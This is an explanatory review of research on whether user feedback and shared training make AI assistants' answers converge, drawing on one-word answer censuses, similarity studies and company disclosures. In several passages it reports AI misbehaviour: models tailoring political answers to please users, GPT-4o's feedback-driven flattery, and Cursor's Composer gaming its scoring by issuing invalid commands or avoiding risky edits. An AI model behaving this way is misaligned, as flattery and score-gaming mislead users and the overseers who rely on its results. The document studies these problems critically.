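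Törnberg and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Any common target requires decisions about which groups to represent, how to combine conflicting views and when to protect a minority. If nobody makes these decisions deliberately, the target depends on market share and on who gives the most feedback. They argue for public participation and independent oversight. Pooling within one company may not be enough if companies attract different publics, yet companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private and cater to their existing users.

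Regularization raises the same problem because someone must choose the point it pulls the models toward. In the simulation, all models share that point. If each company instead uses its own starting model, stronger regularization reduces the audience's influence on the model but preserves the differences from pretraining.

There is also a case for letting models differ. In an article from Stanford's business school, the researcher Andrew Hall suggests that separate models for different political views could lower the stakes, because no company would appear to dictate values to everyone. But he worries that people will choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe. This worry is greatest for factual questions, where a model that pleases its audience can be wrong. Where people want different things, such as brief or detailed answers, giving every model the same target makes some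 of them worse off without making the answers more accurate.

### One model that adapts to each user

A company can also avoid choosing between groups by training one model to answer them differently. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by training each of their three models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with every example stating the user's party. Afterward, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. GPT-OSS's results depended more on the prompt format. When copies of each model were trained on opposite audiences, Mistral's had separated least and Qwen's most. This could mean that adapting to individual users substitutes for a general shift, but the evidence is tentative because there was only one run per model.

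Deployed models already adapt to users' politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model tailors its answers to the person it infers is asking. In every model analyzed in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology predicted the answers better than any other biographical detail.

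Companies differ in how far they allow this. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, randomly varying the political identity the user revealed. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on politics were able to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position.

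Personalization could weaken the pressure toward separate audiences. If two services both gave every group its ideal answers, no group would have a reason to leave either one. This is the exception in Dean and colleagues' theorem, where a group can remain divided between services. But the answers would then still reflect the differences between users, as in the model of personalized writing styles.

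It also complicates any measurement of convergence. Suppose two identical models give answer A to every conservative and B to every liberal, and one model's users are 90% conservative while the other's are 90% liberal. The first gives A in 90% of its conversations and the second in 10%, so comparing their conversation logs would show a gap of 80 percentage points. If researchers put the same question to both models as the same user, they would find no gap.

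## What deployed models show

One way to take the user out of the comparison is to send every model the same short request, with no information about who is asking. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did this with 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. By October, Parikh had extended it to 105 models from more than twenty developers and had sent nearly every request to nearly every model eight times.

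### One-word answers

When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. They said "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool and "rose" 92% of the time when asked for a flower. The most common answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Carrot made up 92% of the vegetables models chose and potato less than 1%, even though potato is the more common word, so models don't simply choose the most common words. The 87 models from major developers were slightly more alike than the whole group, so small or unusual models don't explain the pattern either.

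People's answers vary more than the models'. For 20 categories, Parikh used a survey from around 2004 in which US undergraduates listed examples, and counted only each student's first example. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. Among trees, only 31% of the students listed oak first. Country was an exception, as two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were making lists and the models were not.

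Parikh also scored how much each model's answers differed from the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit, and each halving of that share adds about 1 bit. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from leading US companies and Chinese companies were about equally conventional, averaging 1.54 and 1.59. Scores also varied between releases from the same company.

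| Model family | Early release | Middle release | Recent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 2.06 | GPT-5: 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.1 Pro: 1.34 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.3: 1.44 | 4.7: 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | 3 235B: 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

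GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too at first, but several of its recent models became less conventional again. Opus 5.5, however, scored only 1.35. Some rows mix large and small models, and when Parikh separated them, the six families together showed no significant trend.

Scores can change a lot after the first pretraining run. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 gives far less conventional answers, mostly because it varies them more. A setting can also affect scores. Among 25 models that let users turn off step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 with the default setting and 2.10 with reasoning off.

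### Longer answers

One-word answers are too short to compare for tone or style. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer ones in *Artificial Hivemind*, collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where identical answers would score 1. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose average similarity was 0.81, also used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

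These figures are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests, partly because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Answers from the least similar models in the original study were hardly more alike than these pairs.

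Some repetition remains under the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. That test paired answers from the same model, so the higher rate is evidence that models repeat themselves, but only indirect evidence that different models resemble one another.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinctive answers. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart.

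In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, so the answers concentrated on one image rather than two. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request we can't tell whether models use the image more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

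*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to see whether different companies' models are becoming more alike. It compared models from different companies released at around the same time. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

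The direction was the same in all 1,000 resamplings, which varied the model representing each company. But each model answered each request only once, and the researchers treated its whole list of uses for an object as one text. Models that adopted the same list format could therefore seem more similar without sharing more ideas. Patel and colleagues recommend checking the length and organization of the answers. They also note that their method can't detect hidden links between companies' models, such as shared data or training on one another's output.

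### Where the likeness begins

If user feedback makes models alike, they should become more alike when developers train on it. Fortier and colleagues measured how similar one model's repeated answers were after each stage of post-training.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
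| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For OLMo, nearly all of the similarity was present before preference training, but for Tülu, DPO raised the similarity score by about 0.09. These scores use the same embedding model and collection of requests as Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, in which answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. By that standard, the smaller Tülu model may still have been giving varied ideas after instruction tuning, and preference training may have caused much of its loss of variety. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were largely the same at every training stage.

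Fortier and colleagues then tested whether instruction tuning creates a model's preferences or brings out existing ones. In their metaphor experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, none of the initial training examples were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), but the fine-tuned model still favored certain metaphors, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

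Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image, such as a thief for time, appeared in 1% to 12% when it was the one added. Food images, which the model had never used for these topics, didn't appear after a single example, and the sandwich metaphor for time appeared only when the example was repeated. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. One river example then raised the share of answers that used a river from 57% to 90%. One sandwich example instead lowered that share to 39%, although the model never wrote about a sandwich.

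Base models already have some of these preferences. When Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete a metaphor, the answers varied widely. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, the answers narrowed to a few images. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Pretraining had therefore given the models some shared preferences and some different ones.

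The prompt influences which metaphor a model prefers. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the metaphors for time were rivers, compared with 27% when the examples were less conventional. Fine-tuning can also change the preferred metaphor, and Llama's for language changed from a bridge to a map.

Parikh's results support the same conclusion and measure similarity between models more directly. Parikh gave base models a short list of the census's most common answers in each category and checked which one they assigned the highest probability. The models' top choice was the most common answer overall in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one was 23% in the base model, 54% after instruction tuning and 57% at the end of post-training. Part of the first increase comes from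 the base model learning to answer the question at all.

Fortier and colleagues go too far when they conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Repetition did eventually introduce one for the sandwich. "Serendipity" may be another exception. OLMo's base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. In some of them, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". DPO then reduced the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%, so later training made this model less like the others in that respect.

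### Rival explanations

Overlapping pretraining data would explain why different companies' base models prefer the same answers. But recent pretraining data can include text written by earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting than the others because its pretraining data contained more such text. User feedback that shaped an earlier assistant could therefore influence a new base model through that text.

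Developers also train models directly on other models' answers, and experiments have shown that this can make models more alike. Shared unusual answers would be one sign of this, since common answers could have many sources. Parikh found that for 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with 43 expected by chance. The method couldn't reliably detect a link between any two particular models.

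Some companies start from the same model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 by doing further pretraining and reinforcement learning on the open model Kimi 2.5. If Composer and Kimi give similar answers, the reason may be this shared starting point rather than convergence.

Shared raters, reward models and benchmarks could themselves make assistants more alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one answer above others that people like just as much. Companies that used the same reward model would then all push their assistants toward that answer, even though users don't prefer it.

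These causes can all operate at once, and none requires feedback from a deployed model's users. Base models are already similar before they receive any feedback, so feedback on them can't explain that similarity. User feedback could still increase the similarity later, as DPO seems to have done for Tülu.

### What companies disclose about live feedback

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

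Users who tried the new version of GPT‑4o before its release liked it, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to return to this version daily. OpenAI had earlier admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

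Ratings may have been only a small part of the feedback OpenAI used. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

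The episode makes it plausible that user feedback can noticeably change a widely used assistant. It doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also doesn't show convergence, which would require comparing the assistant with another company's model.

Cursor trains Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company calls its approach unusual, because most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a new model only every few months.

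Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which the feedback system distorted what the same company's Composer model learned. They at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers corrected both problems. A competitor with the same users but a different scoring system might have avoided these problems or had others, so similar customers don't guarantee similar feedback. Jackson and colleagues are also considering versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would intentionally receive different feedback.

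### Whether several companies' models moved the same way

By Patel and colleagues' measures, different companies' models have become somewhat more similar since 2023. In the one-word census, four of the six major model families moved toward the common answers. But these trends come from comparing successive releases, which differ in pretraining, instruction data and size as well as in feedback. The trends would look much the same if developers had just started using more of the same synthetic data.

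The companies could test the effect of feedback directly. Each would train two versions of its model from the same checkpoint, one with user feedback and one without. Suppose the two companies' versions without feedback gave different answers to 30% of new questions, and their versions with feedback differed on 20%. If repeated training runs gave similar figures, the feedback would have made the models more alike.

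When a company announces that it has started using a new signal, outsiders can try a weaker test. They can compare how its model changed after that date with how competitors' models changed if their training stayed the same. They would also need to know how much answers vary without a new signal, and Parikh provides a benchmark. The difference in 41 models' answers between July and the autumn of 2026 was barely larger than the difference between two random halves of the same data.

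The choice of questions also matters, because if users and base models both favor rivers, a shift toward rivers fits every explanation. Flattery is a better test if base models don't already favor it, especially if one company rewards users' approval and another does not. Even then, a sudden change may not come from training. To reduce GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. This reduced the flattery before the company restored the earlier version of the model.

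To separate the causes fully, researchers would need company records showing which model wrote each rated answer, what kind of user rated it, which training run used the rating and how much weight it had. Without these records, two assistants that both become more flattering may have learned it from similar users, from the same paid raters or from each other's answers. Two assistants that stay different may have received the same feedback without converging, or they may have received different feedback, since people with different politics tend to choose different assistants.
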